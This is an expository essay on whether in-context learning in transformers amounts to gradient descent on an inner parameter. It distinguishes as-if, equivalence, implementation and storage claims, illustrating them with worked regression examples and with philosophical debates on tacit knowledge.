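# Does calling in-context learning gradient descent presuppose an underlying parameter? Behavioural and parametric descriptions of learned algorithms

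## In-context learning, gradient descent and the claim that joins them

In-context learning is a language model's ability to get better at a task from examples in its input while its parameters, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. Gradient descent, the standard method for training such models, repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers, each time in the direction that most quickly reduces a measure of error. Since 2022, a number of researchers have argued that in-context learning is a case of gradient descent, which the model runs as it reads the examples in its prompt.

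Defenders of the claim that in-context learning is gradient descent mean that it updates a set of numbers other than the model's weights. The claim looks wrong at first because gradient descent works by changing numbers, and in-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. Much of the argument depends on distinguishing the two sets.

### Transformers and in-context learning

The models in question are transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, a step called attention compares the vector at each position with those at earlier positions and adds in a mixture of their contents, with the best matches contributing most. A small feed-forward network, called a multi-layer perceptron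 (MLP), then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass.

Two kinds of number take part in this. The *model weights* are the entries of the matrices that the layers use for comparing, mixing and processing. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every prompt; the usual symbol for the whole collection is $\theta$. The *activations* are the vectors themselves and everything else that the network computes from a particular prompt. A new prompt gives new activations and the same $\theta$. (The shares in the attention step often go by the name "attention weights", which is unfortunate, because they are activations.)

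*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" as a language example. A capable model continues with "dog". The two finished pairs are the context and "chien" is the query. The model is given no instruction to translate, and its weights don't change.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They typically put 10 to 100 examples in the prompt and did not update $\theta$. They described two loops. The outer loop is training, which changes $\theta$ over a very large body of text. The inner loop is whatever happens within a forward pass when the model picks up a task. They deliberately did not specify what that is, and a footnote explains that the term leaves open whether the model learns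 a new task from scratch or recognises one from training.

Transformers, at least small ones, can either recognise a task memorised in training or learn a new one from the prompt. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. When the set contained few chains, the network memorised them and used the prompt only to identify which chain had produced it. When the set contained enough chains, the network estimated the transition probabilities from the prompt, which also worked for chains outside the training set. The proposal that in-context learning is gradient descent concerns the second case, where the network has to work out the answer from the examples.

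### Linear regression and learning rules

Nearly all the exact results on the subject concern linear regression, because there one can write down what each candidate method would predict. The data are $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers and $y_i$ is a single number. The aim is to find a weight vector $w$, also of $d$ numbers, for which the product $w^\top x_i$ comes close to $y_i$. The squared loss measures how far off a given $w$ is:

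$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w^\top x_i - y_i\right)^2 .$$

The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ collects the slopes of this loss in each of the $d$ directions. One step of gradient descent moves $w$ the opposite way, by an amount that a learning rate $\eta$ controls:

$$w' = w - \eta\,\nabla L(w) = w - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w^\top x_i - y_i\right)x_i .$$

Each example pulls $w$ along its own input $x_i$, and pulls harder the larger the current error on it. (Some papers leave out the factor $1/2N$, a difference that a rescaled learning rate absorbs.)

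For this loss there is also a direct solution. Let $X$ be the matrix with the inputs as its rows and $y$ the column of outputs. *Least squares* gives the $w$ with the smallest possible loss,

$$w_{\text{LS}} = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y ,$$

provided the inverse exists. With fewer examples than dimensions it does not: infinitely many vectors then fit the data equally well, and the usual convention is to take the shortest. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty on long vectors. It minimises $\sum_i (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ for some $\lambda > 0$, with the solution

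$$w_{\lambda} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

In a case small enough to work by hand, $d = 1$, the context is $(1, 1), (2, 4)$ and the query is $3$, so $X^\top X = 5$ and $X^\top y = 9$. Least squares gives $w = 9/5 = 1.8$ and predicts $5.4$. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ gives $w = 9/6 = 1.5$ and predicts $4.5$. One step of gradient descent from $w = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$ gives $w = 0.45$ and predicts $1.35$. A second step gives $w = 0.7875$ and predicts about $2.36$. Each further step closes a quarter of the remaining distance to $1.8$.

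All of these are *learning rules*, which map a dataset to a predictor, a function from queries to predictions. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) writes the prediction as $\mathcal{A}(D)(x)$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning rule, $D$ is the dataset and $x$ is the query. "Gradient descent" covers a family of learning rules, one for each choice of starting point, learning rate and number of steps, so a claim that a model does gradient descent is vague until someone specifies those choices.

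This definition does not include a parameter. The nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the input in the dataset closest to the query and returns that input's output, also satisfies it. In the example above, the rule returns $4$ without fitting any $w$.

A transformer with fixed weights also counts as a learning algorithm, as long as its prompts consist of a dataset followed by a query. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) points out that, on the surface, an in-context learner takes in training data and returns predictions as any learning algorithm does, and that ordinary least squares could equally be called an in-context learner for linear models. The transformer is unusual because its rule comes from training $\theta$ on many prompts rather than from a person writing it.

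### Where the claim came from

Garg and colleagues supplied the test bed. For each prompt, they drew a new vector $w^*$ of 20 random numbers, drew random inputs $x_i$, computed each output as $y_i = w^{*\top}x_i$, and arranged them as $x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{query}}$. The correct continuation is $w^{*\top}x_{\text{query}}$. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million weights from scratch on these prompts, which contained no text, for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each. Then they froze $\theta$ and tested the model on new vectors.

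The network's average squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero would score 1. Least squares, the optimal method here, reaches exactly zero after 20. The network could not have reached its accuracy by recalling vectors from training. It had seen 32 million of them, and Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best-fitting one would leave an error of about 0.2. When they trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors, the network reached a similar accuracy, although the best-fitting of those would have left an error of about 0.5.

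So the network had acquired a learning rule whose predictions come close to those of least squares. We can't tell from the predictions alone how the network computes them, because gradient descent from $w = 0$ reaches the least-squares solution if it takes enough small steps, and so does any other sound way of solving the equations.

Three groups then proposed gradient descent as the answer, or a large part of it. Akyürek and colleagues put forward the hypothesis that in-context learners encode smaller models in their activations and train those models on the context; they showed that suitable transformer weights can carry out the steps, and looked for traces of them in trained networks. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, a paper in circulation since 2022, got one step out of a single simplified attention layer and stated the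 general hypothesis most boldly: in transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence, gradient-based optimisation of a loss built from the context is what implements in-context learning. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, carried the idea over to pretrained language models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, under the name of implicit fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning proper is further training of $\theta$ on examples of one task.)

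The regression networks differ greatly from GPT. The Alignment Forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* objects that von Oswald and colleagues can seem to be explaining large language models when they study small networks, usually of one layer, on toy regression problems. This is a fair warning about their paper's title, but in the body of the paper they say they expect their findings on simplified attention "to only explain a limited part of a complex process".

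Whether in-context learning is gradient descent is still in dispute. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared the two on a pretrained language model and concluded that their equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, still list gradient descent as one theory among several, alongside Bayesian inference and pattern-copying circuits called induction heads. The experiments in *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) suggest that in-context learning resembles both gradient descent and nearest-neighbour classifiers, so resemblance alone may not settle the question. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls in-context learning a "poorly understood learning paradigm".

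### Model weights and the inner parameter

Shen and colleagues give the textbook definition of gradient descent, an iterative algorithm to "minimize a given objective with respect to model parameters". Their formula computes a new $\theta$ from the old one, but $\theta$ doesn't change during in-context learning. If the definition holds and in-context learning is gradient descent, it must minimize the objective by updating something other than $\theta$.

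The candidate is the *inner parameter*, the weight vector of the much smaller model that the network is said to fit to the context. In the regression problem, this is $w$. In the experiment of Garg and colleagues, $\theta$ has 9.5 million entries and an inner parameter would have 20. $\theta$ changes over 500,000 training steps and is then fixed. An inner parameter would start afresh with each prompt and change, if at all, during a forward pass. The network's saved file contains $\theta$ but not $w$, which, if it exists, is somewhere in the activations.

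The vector $w^*$ that the experimenter used to generate the data is different from $w$. It exists in the experimenter's code, but the network need not have a counterpart to it, just as the nearest-neighbour rule does not gain a weight vector when it is run on linear data.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing $\theta$ with $w$. Frozen weights rule out gradient descent on $\theta$ at test time, but some people wrongly conclude that they also rule it out on $w$. The opposite mistake is to take a result about $w$ in a regression network as evidence that a chatbot fine-tunes itself whenever somebody types in a few examples. Training adds to the confusion because it does use gradient descent on $\theta$. That process gave the network its learning rule and ended before the first test prompt.

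The comparison by Shen and colleagues shows why the choice of parameter matters. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, on the same examples they gave it in the prompt, updating either all of $\theta$ or selected parts of it. The two procedures changed the model's outputs in different ways. This is strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning amounts to ordinary fine-tuning. It is much weaker evidence against the claim by Akyürek and colleagues, because their small model is in the activations and need not coincide with any part of $\theta$ that one could fine-tune. Shen and colleagues treat descent on an "implicit sub-model" as a separate claim with its own weaknesses.

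There are options besides $\theta$ and $w$. Dai and colleagues describe updates to a prompt-dependent matrix within the attention computation. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) work with a change to $\theta$ that would have the same effect on the output as the context, and they state explicitly that the network never makes this change. All these papers use the terms "weights" and "updates", so a reader who goes by the vocabulary will think they agree.

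Even for plain regression, predictions alone don't show whether $w$ exists inside the network. In the earlier small example, the context is $(1,1), (2,4)$ and the query is $3$. If a network outputs $1.35$, its answer matches one gradient step from zero at a learning rate of $0.1$. Someone doing the calculation on paper would first find $w = 0.45$, but the output doesn't show whether the network did the same.

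## Behavioural, parametric and mechanistic descriptions of a learning procedure

Given the examples $(1,1)$ and $(2,4)$ and the query $3$, a network outputs $1.35$. We could give three kinds of description of what it did, and different evidence would refute each kind.

A *behavioural description* specifies only the learning rule $\mathcal{A}$, meaning which predictions follow from which data. It may be a formula, a program or a list of answers. Two formulas that always give the same predictions are the same behavioural description in different notation.

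A *parametric description* splits the rule into two functions:

$$\mathcal{A}(D)(x) = g\big(F(D),\,x\big), \qquad F(D) = w .$$

$F$ turns the data into a parameter $w$, and $g$ turns $w$ and the query into a prediction. In the example, $F(D) = 0.45$ and $g$ multiplies it by the query. For gradient descent, $F$ computes a series $w_0, w_1, \dots, w_k$, using the update rule to get each vector from the one before. Any learning procedure can be split this way, because $w$ can be the whole dataset, which gives even the nearest-neighbour rule a "parameter". So a parametric description is informative only if it limits what $w$ may be, for instance to a vector of $d$ numbers.

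A *mechanistic description* specifies the states a network passes through to reach its prediction and how each state depends on earlier ones. It also implies what would happen if someone changed one of those states and let the rest of the computation run. The description can therefore be false even if it matches every prediction the network makes.

Only a wrong prediction can refute a parametric description, just as with a behavioural one. A parametric description is easy to mistake for a mechanistic one because an equation like $w' = w - \eta\nabla L(w)$ reads like a set of instructions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a bicyclist rounding a corner. A complicated set of equations describes the ride correctly, but the rider needn't know any of them. The speed and angle of lean in those equations are properties of the bicycle, whereas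 the $w$ in a parametric description may not correspond to anything in the network. Akyürek and colleagues, for example, fit a weight vector to a model's answers on many queries. The fit returns a vector even for a rule that isn't linear, so getting a vector doesn't show that the model contains it.

### Behavioural and mechanistic definitions

Computer scientists draw a related distinction between a program's *extensional* properties, which concern what outputs it gives for which inputs, and its *intensional* properties (with an "s"), which concern how it gets there. For example, one program might sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours, and another by sorting the two halves and merging them. The two programs are extensionally equal but intensionally different.

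In research on transformers, the term *induction head* has both a behavioural and a mechanistic definition. The attention step in a transformer layer usually consists of several units working side by side, called attention heads. An induction head is one that continues a repeated pattern: if the text contains A B and later A again, it favours B. Some researchers define it behaviourally, as a head that scores highly on two tests with repeated random sequences: whether it attends to the token that followed the earlier A, and whether it makes that token more likely as the next output. Others define it mechanistically, as a head that finds where to copy from by using the marks of an earlier head, which labels each position with the token that came before it.

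The two definitions don't identify the same set of heads. Even in very small models, heads that pass the behavioural tests often do other work as well, so a high score is a poor predictor of what removing the head will break. Anyone who conflates the two definitions will greatly overestimate how well researchers understand the internals of large models.

Behavioural definitions are easier to check, though, since one only has to run the system. They also remain usable when the theory of the mechanism is wrong. People could recognise fire by its heat and colour even when the leading theory wrongly held that burning released a substance called phlogiston. Sometimes only the behaviour matters, and somebody who wants to know how accurate a network will be on prompts like those already tested can ignore its workings.

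A correct mechanistic description is harder to get but supports more predictions, including how the system will respond to unfamiliar inputs and to damage. These predictions are a large part of the appeal of calling in-context learning gradient descent. Someone who accepts that description will expect the network to respond as gradient descent would to a wildly wrong example, or to inputs ten times the usual size, but a match on ordinary prompts doesn't justify that expectation.

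### Four claims about gradient descent

"The model does gradient descent" can mean at least four things.

The *as-if claim* is that the model's predictions match those of gradient descent on a stated range of inputs. To test it, one compares predictions, having first chosen a version of gradient descent and decided how close a match has to be. Akyürek and colleagues measure the match between two learning rules by the squared prediction difference,

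$$\mathrm{SPD}(\mathcal{A}_1,\mathcal{A}_2)=\mathbb{E}_{D,\,x'}\big(\mathcal{A}_1(D)(x')-\mathcal{A}_2(D)(x')\big)^2 ,$$

an average over randomly drawn datasets $D$ and queries $x'$. There is no $w$ in this formula. The result also depends on where the datasets come from, and two rules with a difference of zero may disagree about prompts that the random draw never produces.

The *equivalence claim* is that one can rewrite the model's computation exactly as gradient descent on some parameter. The evidence is a derivation from the network's equations, which covers untested inputs as well as tested ones. The claim's weakness is that whoever writes the derivation chooses the parameter and the loss. With enough freedom, a rewriting may exist for networks that nobody would call learners. The parameter may also never actually change, like the model weights in the work of Dherin and colleagues.

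The *implementation claim* is that the network's internal steps correspond to steps of gradient descent, and continue to do so when someone intervenes on them. A person who makes this claim has to specify which internal quantity plays the part of, say, the error on the second example. An experimenter can then change that quantity and check whether the output moves as gradient descent would with the changed error. (Causal abstraction is a formal framework for such tests.)

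The *storage claim* is that some activations encode the inner parameter and that later steps use the encoded value as that parameter. An experimenter can test this by overwriting an encoding of $0.45$ with an encoding of $0.9$. If the claim is true, the answer to the query $3$ should change from $1.35$ to $2.7$, and the answer to the query $10$ should change from $4.5$ to $9$. Reading $w$ off the activations isn't sufficient evidence, because a network can contain information that its later steps don't use.

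A network that implements gradient descent exactly makes the same predictions as gradient descent, and its steps give a way to rewrite its computation as gradient descent. So the implementation claim entails both the equivalence claim and the as-if claim. The equivalence claim also entails an as-if claim, but only for the version of gradient descent in the rewriting, which need not be the intended one. For example, descent on an unusual loss over a large prompt-dependent matrix won't in general make the same predictions as descent on the squared loss over $w$. An exact match on every possible input would amount to an equivalence, since the formula for gradient descent could replace the network's own. Experiments never establish such a match, because they measure approximate matches on a sample of inputs.

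The storage claim doesn't entail any of the others. A network could solve the least-squares equations directly, keep the result $w = 1.8$ and multiply it by each query. It would store an inner parameter without doing gradient descent.

Nor does the implementation claim entail the storage claim. One gradient step from $w = 0$ gives the prediction

$$\Big(\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} x \;=\; \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,\big(x_i^\top x\big).$$

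The bracket on the left is the new $w$, so in this case the left side is $0.45 \times 3$. The right side multiplies each example's input by the query first. With $\eta/N = 0.05$, the two examples contribute $0.05 \times 1 \times 3 = 0.15$ and $0.05 \times 4 \times 6 = 1.2$, for a total of $1.35$. A network that works this way has states corresponding to each example's error and its contribution to the answer, but no state that holds the new $w$, $0.45$. If an experimenter doubles the second error from $4$ to $8$, the answer becomes $2.55$, exactly as it would if gradient descent had started from that error.

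A critic might reply that a procedure which never forms $w$ is not gradient descent, because gradient descent by definition changes a parameter. On this strict definition, implementing gradient descent does entail storing a parameter, but only because the definition requires it. This is one instance of a wider problem about when two algorithms count as the same. The looser usage seems better here, because different experiments test whether a network responds to errors as gradient descent does and whether it stores a weight vector. The strict usage would force a single answer to both questions.

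### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Philosophers and linguists had much the same dispute about grammar half a century ago. Quine's *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970) imagines two grammars of English, one in the old Latin style and one by the linguist Otto Jespersen, which determine the same infinite set of well-formed sentences. Boys in one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys in another school learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Quine said that both grammars *fit* the behaviour of all the boys, because they describe it truly, but that each *guides* only half of them, because guiding requires the grammar to be a cause of the behaviour. He also held that a rule guides speakers only if they know it and can state it, so neither grammar guides native speakers of English, although both fit their behaviour.

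Quine questioned Noam Chomsky's view that native speakers implicitly follow one particular grammar, although they can't state it. He asked what evidence could favour one of two extensionally equivalent grammars over the other. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Observing which sentences people accept can't settle which division is right. Asking them doesn't help either, because the linguists don't understand the question themselves, which is why they are looking for a test. Quine didn't dismiss Chomsky's view as nonsense, and he allowed that other dispositions might provide a criterion, such as a readiness to make some transformations or inferences and not others.

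The general view is that Chomsky answered these arguments. King disagrees in *Quine and Chomsky* and favours an approach from the philosopher Michael Devitt that accepts Quine's criticisms without giving up generative grammar.

Quine's strict notion of guiding doesn't apply to a regression network, because the network can't state rules. An implementation claim is of Chomsky's intermediate kind, so the demand for a criterion applies to it in full. Researchers who study networks are better placed to meet that demand than linguists were. Quine wanted any talk of implicit guidance to connect with dispositions to behave observably in observable circumstances. An overwritten activation is an observable circumstance in a fairly ordinary sense, so interventions on a network may well meet his requirement.

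Cognitive scientists made similar distinctions. Zenon Pylyshyn called a computer model weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also gets them by the same process. He took timing as one kind of evidence for strong equivalence, because problems that take a person longer should also take the model more steps. Timing is little help with transformers, because a network of fixed depth does the same amount of arithmetic for an easy regression problem as for a hard one of the same length.

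The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level concerns its representations and steps, and the implementational level concerns its physical hardware. Behavioural descriptions belong to the computational level. Mechanistic descriptions of a network mostly belong to the algorithmic level, and so does the implementation claim, despite its name. A parametric description has no level of its own, since it may just be a convenient way to write the function down.

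Akyürek and colleagues place their behavioural tests at Marr's computational level, but they describe the aim as finding the "kind of algorithms" that in-context learning implements. Comparing predictions isn't enough to do this, because it can't distinguish between algorithms that compute the same function.

### Evans's toy language

In *Reply*, a chapter on semantic theory and tacit knowledge, Gareth Evans (1981) proposed a way to choose. He considered a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 sentences. One theory of its meanings has a separate axiom for each sentence. Another has 21 axioms: ten state what the names refer to, ten state what the predicates are true of, and one states how a name and a predicate combine. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories, so they describe equally well which judgements a speaker makes.

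For Evans, the compositional theory and the list differ in the causal structure they ascribe to the speaker. Wright (1986) quotes the key passage in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*. Tacit knowledge of the compositional theory requires twenty underlying states, one for each word. Two of them help to explain the speaker's response to any given sentence, and each one helps to explain the responses to ten sentences. Tacit knowledge of the list would require a hundred separate states. Evans thought that neurophysiology could settle which theory a speaker tacitly knows, but that patterns of learning and loss would be strong evidence even without it. A speaker with the twenty states should understand a new sentence after meeting its two words in other sentences. If illness or injury stops that speaker from understanding one sentence, the speaker should tend to lose the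 others that share a word with it.

Evans didn't mean that speakers believe the axioms. A person who believes that a food is poisonous can avoid it, hide it from the children or serve it to an enemy, whereas a state that corresponds to an axiom about a name is used only to interpret sentences containing that name. His account is useful for networks partly because it allows that a network could have an inner parameter, in the sense that a single state is a common cause of its answers to many queries, without having any beliefs about that parameter.

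One of Wright's objections was that the evidence doesn't favour the compositional theory. A theorist could keep the list of 100 axioms and add the hypothesis that a single brain state lies behind all the sentences containing a particular name. This would explain the patterns of learning and loss equally well. Similarly, if damage to one activation in a network spoils the answers to every query, the answers have a common cause, but that cause may not be a weight vector. A device that stored a separate answer for each query and had one amplifier at its output would also lose all its answers together if the amplifier failed.

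Wright also asked why Evans needed only twenty states for 21 axioms. Nothing can be derived from the theory without the axiom about combination, yet no disposition corresponds to that axiom. A third theory avoids the mismatch by building the combination rule into each of the ten predicate axioms. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) credits the philosopher Martin Davies with a way to distinguish this theory from the one with 21 axioms by looking at how a speaker's judgements change when the speaker revises an axiom.

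Evans's account was also criticised as circular, because it defined tacit knowledge of a name by what the speaker would judge given tacit knowledge of a predicate, and vice versa. Davies's criterion of 1987, as the book chapter *Interpreting Images* explains it, avoids the circularity by mentioning only whole sentences. For example, if the axioms that give the meanings of "Harry is sad" and "John is happy" also suffice for the meaning of "Harry is happy", then the states that explain the speaker's judgements about the first two sentences must also suffice to explain the judgement about the third. A speaker tacitly knows a theory if this holds for every such overlap among its axioms.

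Davies then found a counterexample to his own criterion. In it, a brain has a hundred compartments, each containing the meaning of one sentence. By coincidence, the compartments form a grid, with one row for each name and one column for each predicate, and nutrients reach them along the rows and columns. If a row closes, the speaker loses every sentence containing that row's name. This is the pattern of loss that Evans wanted, although the brain contains only a list. Davies therefore added the condition that if the speaker changes a judgement about one sentence, corresponding changes to the related sentences must follow from it. The grid fails this test because a new entry in one compartment leaves the other 99 unchanged.

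*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* questions whether the repair is final, because someone might invent a nutrient story for the new condition too. That is probably right, since one could wire the compartments so that a change to any entry rewrites the rest of its row. But then it is hard to see why the contents should still be called a mere list. If every change spreads just as a change to a single axiom would, the row has become one state that happens to occupy ten places. The post also objects that such causal patterns don't amount to *knowledge* at all. This hardly matters for networks, because the implementation and storage claims don't require knowledge.

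As an alternative to Evans's account, Wright suggested starting from a program. To explain how pigeons find their way home, one would first work out a procedure that gets from the available cues to a direction of flight, and then investigate how the bird embodies it. Wright saw no reason why the items in the program should correspond one-to-one to states of the brain, so his approach also allows for a parameter that is spread over many activations. Akyürek and colleagues took much the same route, from constructions to trained networks. But Wright admitted that what it means for a system to "embody" information still needed clarifying. *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), a chapter by Alexander Miller, argues that Wright's proposal in fact presupposes Evans and Davies's requirement that the structure of the theory mirror the causal structure of the speaker's abilities. This requirement does look hard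 to avoid, because a program whose steps had no such match with the causes of the pigeon's behaviour would only fit that behaviour.

### A lookup table for gradient descent

The standard example of right behaviour from the wrong mechanism is a machine that Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It stores a reply for every sensible conversation up to a certain length. It answers as an intelligent person would, but it only looks up its replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence.

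One can build a small lookup table for regression. If each prompt contains two examples and one query, and every number is a whole number from 0 to 9, there are $10^5 = 100{,}000$ possible prompts. For each prompt, somebody calculates the prediction after one gradient step from zero, at a learning rate of $0.1$, and writes it in the table. The row for $(1,1), (2,4)$ and the query $3$ contains $1.35$. Any prompt can then be answered by finding its row.

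The table satisfies the as-if claim exactly over its whole range. It also satisfies the equivalence claim there, because replacing the table with the formula for a gradient step would change no answers. (Requiring the replacement to preserve the steps as well would turn this into an implementation claim.) The implementation claim is false because nothing in the lookup corresponds to the error on an example, and changing an entry alters only one answer. Gradient descent did take place, but it finished before the first query arrived. The storage claim is also false, since the table contains predictions and no weights.

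With a small change, the table satisfies the storage claim. The new table has one row for each pair of examples, 10,000 in all, and each row contains $w$, which the device multiplies by the query. If someone overwrites $0.45$ with $0.9$, the answers to all queries about those two examples double. This device stores and uses an inner parameter, but it doesn't implement gradient descent, because it looks the parameter up.

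The reply to Block does not apply here. One can dispute whether a conversation machine's answers would reveal how it works, but the regression table agrees with gradient descent by construction, so their outputs are the same for every input the table covers.

No finite set of observed answers can rule out a lookup table, because some table contains all of them. But a table with large gaps is unlikely to pass a random test. Suppose a table, fixed before testing, gives right answers to half of all possible prompts and wrong answers to the rest. Its chance of getting 20 randomly chosen prompts right is about one in a million. A complete table would pass, but it would have to be enormous. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, a prompt with 40 examples and a query consists of 860 numbers. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be $10^{860}$ possible prompts, and a network with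 9.5 million weights could not store that many separate answers.

Behaviour and a limit on size can therefore together rule out the table, but they can't establish that the network does gradient descent, because rival procedures are compact too. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out one gradient step on an example in a constant number of layers, using vectors whose length grows in proportion to $d$. They proved that it can also carry out one update of a ridge-regression solution in a constant number of layers, using vectors whose length grows as $d^2$.

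## Gradient descent carried out without a stored weight vector

A gradient step on a linear model moves the weight vector from $w$ to $w+\Delta w$, which changes the error on every example. Keeping $w$ fixed and changing the examples instead can produce exactly the same errors. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues rests on this fact, which takes one line of algebra:

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big((w+\Delta w)^\top x_i-y_i\big)^2=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(w^\top x_i-(y_i-\Delta w^\top x_i)\big)^2 .$$

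The left side is the loss after the step, with new weights and the old targets $y_i$. The right side has the old weights and new targets, $y_i-\Delta w^\top x_i$. Each bracket has the same value on both sides, so the *residuals*, the gaps between targets and predictions, are the same too. (For a model with several outputs, $w$ becomes a matrix $W$ and nothing else changes.)

This regrouping works for any $\Delta w$. Someone who solved the problem by least squares could also subtract the solution's predictions from the targets. So a network that changes its targets is doing gradient descent only if the changes match those produced by the gradient step, $\Delta w=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (y_i-w^\top x_i)\,x_i$.

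### One attention layer as one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that a single layer of linear self-attention can make exactly these changes. "Linear" means that the layer has no softmax, which turns attention scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Each example is a single token, the vector $(x_i, y_i)$. The query, $x_q$, has its own token, with a placeholder where the target would be.

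An attention layer multiplies each token by three matrices of model weights to get a key $k$, a query vector $q$ and a value $v$. (Every token has a query vector, including the examples.) Token $j$ then changes by

$$P\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_j),$$

where $P$ is a fourth matrix of model weights. In the construction, the key and query matrices copy the $x$ part of a token, so $k_i^\top q_j$ is just $x_i^\top x_j$. The value matrix computes $w_0^\top x_i-y_i$, the error that the starting weights $w_0$ make on example $i$. $P$ multiplies everything by $\eta/N$. The last entry of token $j$ therefore becomes

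$$y_j+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_0^\top x_i-y_i)\,(x_i^\top x_j)\;=\;y_j-\Delta w^\top x_j ,$$

which is the new target. The $x$ part stays as it was.

The query token follows the same rule. Its last entry starts at $-w_0^\top x_q$, which is zero if $w_0$ is zero, and the layer changes it to $-(w_0+\Delta w)^\top x_q$. Multiplying this by $-1$ gives the prediction after one gradient step, although no token contains the updated weight vector $w_0+\Delta w$.

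Whether a computer running the layer forms $\Delta w$ depends on the order of multiplication, as in the one-step formula of the previous section. If the program computes the scores $k_i^\top q_j$ first, it never forms $\Delta w$. But because the layer has no softmax, the program can instead sum the products $v_i k_i^\top$ first, and one row of the resulting matrix, multiplied by $\eta/N$, is $-\Delta w$. Von Oswald and colleagues cite earlier work showing that linear self-attention is equivalent to networks with "fast weights", which keep such a matrix as working memory. So two programs can run the same layer and produce the same outputs, though only one of them holds the weight change in memory. When researchers ask whether a network stores $w$, they normally mean in the token vectors, and this construction does not store it there.

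### One example in three forms

Suppose the examples are $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, the query is $3$, the initial weight is $w=0$ and the learning rate is $0.1$. Both examples lie on the line $y=2x$, so the prediction for the query will approach $6$ if gradient descent runs long enough.

In the *weight form*, the textbook version, the gradient at $w=0$ is $\frac12(-2\cdot 1-4\cdot 2)=-5$. The first step gives $w=0.5$ and the prediction $1.5$. The gradient is then $-3.75$, so the second step gives $w=0.875$ and the prediction $2.625$.

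In the *target form*, $w$ stays at zero and the attention layer changes the tokens. For the query token, the scores are $1\cdot 3=3$ and $2\cdot 3=6$ and the values are $-2$ and $-4$. The products sum to $-30$, and multiplying by $\eta/N=0.05$ gives $-1.5$. The same calculation lowers the target $2$ to $1.5$ and the target $4$ to $3$. A second layer with the same weights repeats the calculation on the new targets.

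The *kernel form*, also called the dual form, keeps the original data and gives each example a coefficient $\alpha_i$. The prediction is $\sum_i \alpha_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)$, and each step adds $\eta/N$ times an example's current residual to its coefficient. After one step the coefficients are $0.05\times 2=0.1$ and $0.05\times 4=0.2$, and the prediction is $0.1\times 3+0.2\times 6=1.5$.

| Steps | Weight $w$ | Targets | Query entry | Coefficients | Prediction |
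|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2, 4 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5, 3 | −1.5 | 0.1, 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 1.125, 2.25 | −2.625 | 0.175, 0.35 | 2.625 |

The three forms agree because, for a linear model, the gradient depends on $w$ only through the residuals. The target form stores the residuals in the tokens, and the kernel form can recompute them from the coefficients. If the three forms have the same residuals before a step, they make the same change and have the same residuals after it. If $w$ starts at zero, it always equals $\sum_i\alpha_i x_i$, so anyone who has the coefficients and the inputs can recover it.

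*CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023) calls the "transformed target" view unnatural to work with and its extension from one layer to several unclear. Whether the view is unnatural is a matter of taste, but Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that the extension holds. With weights of this type, the query entry after $\ell$ layers is exactly $-w_\ell^\top x_q$, where $w_\ell$ is the result of $\ell$ gradient steps from zero. Their proof also covers *preconditioned* steps, in which a fixed matrix multiplies the gradient so that the step is longer in some directions than in others.

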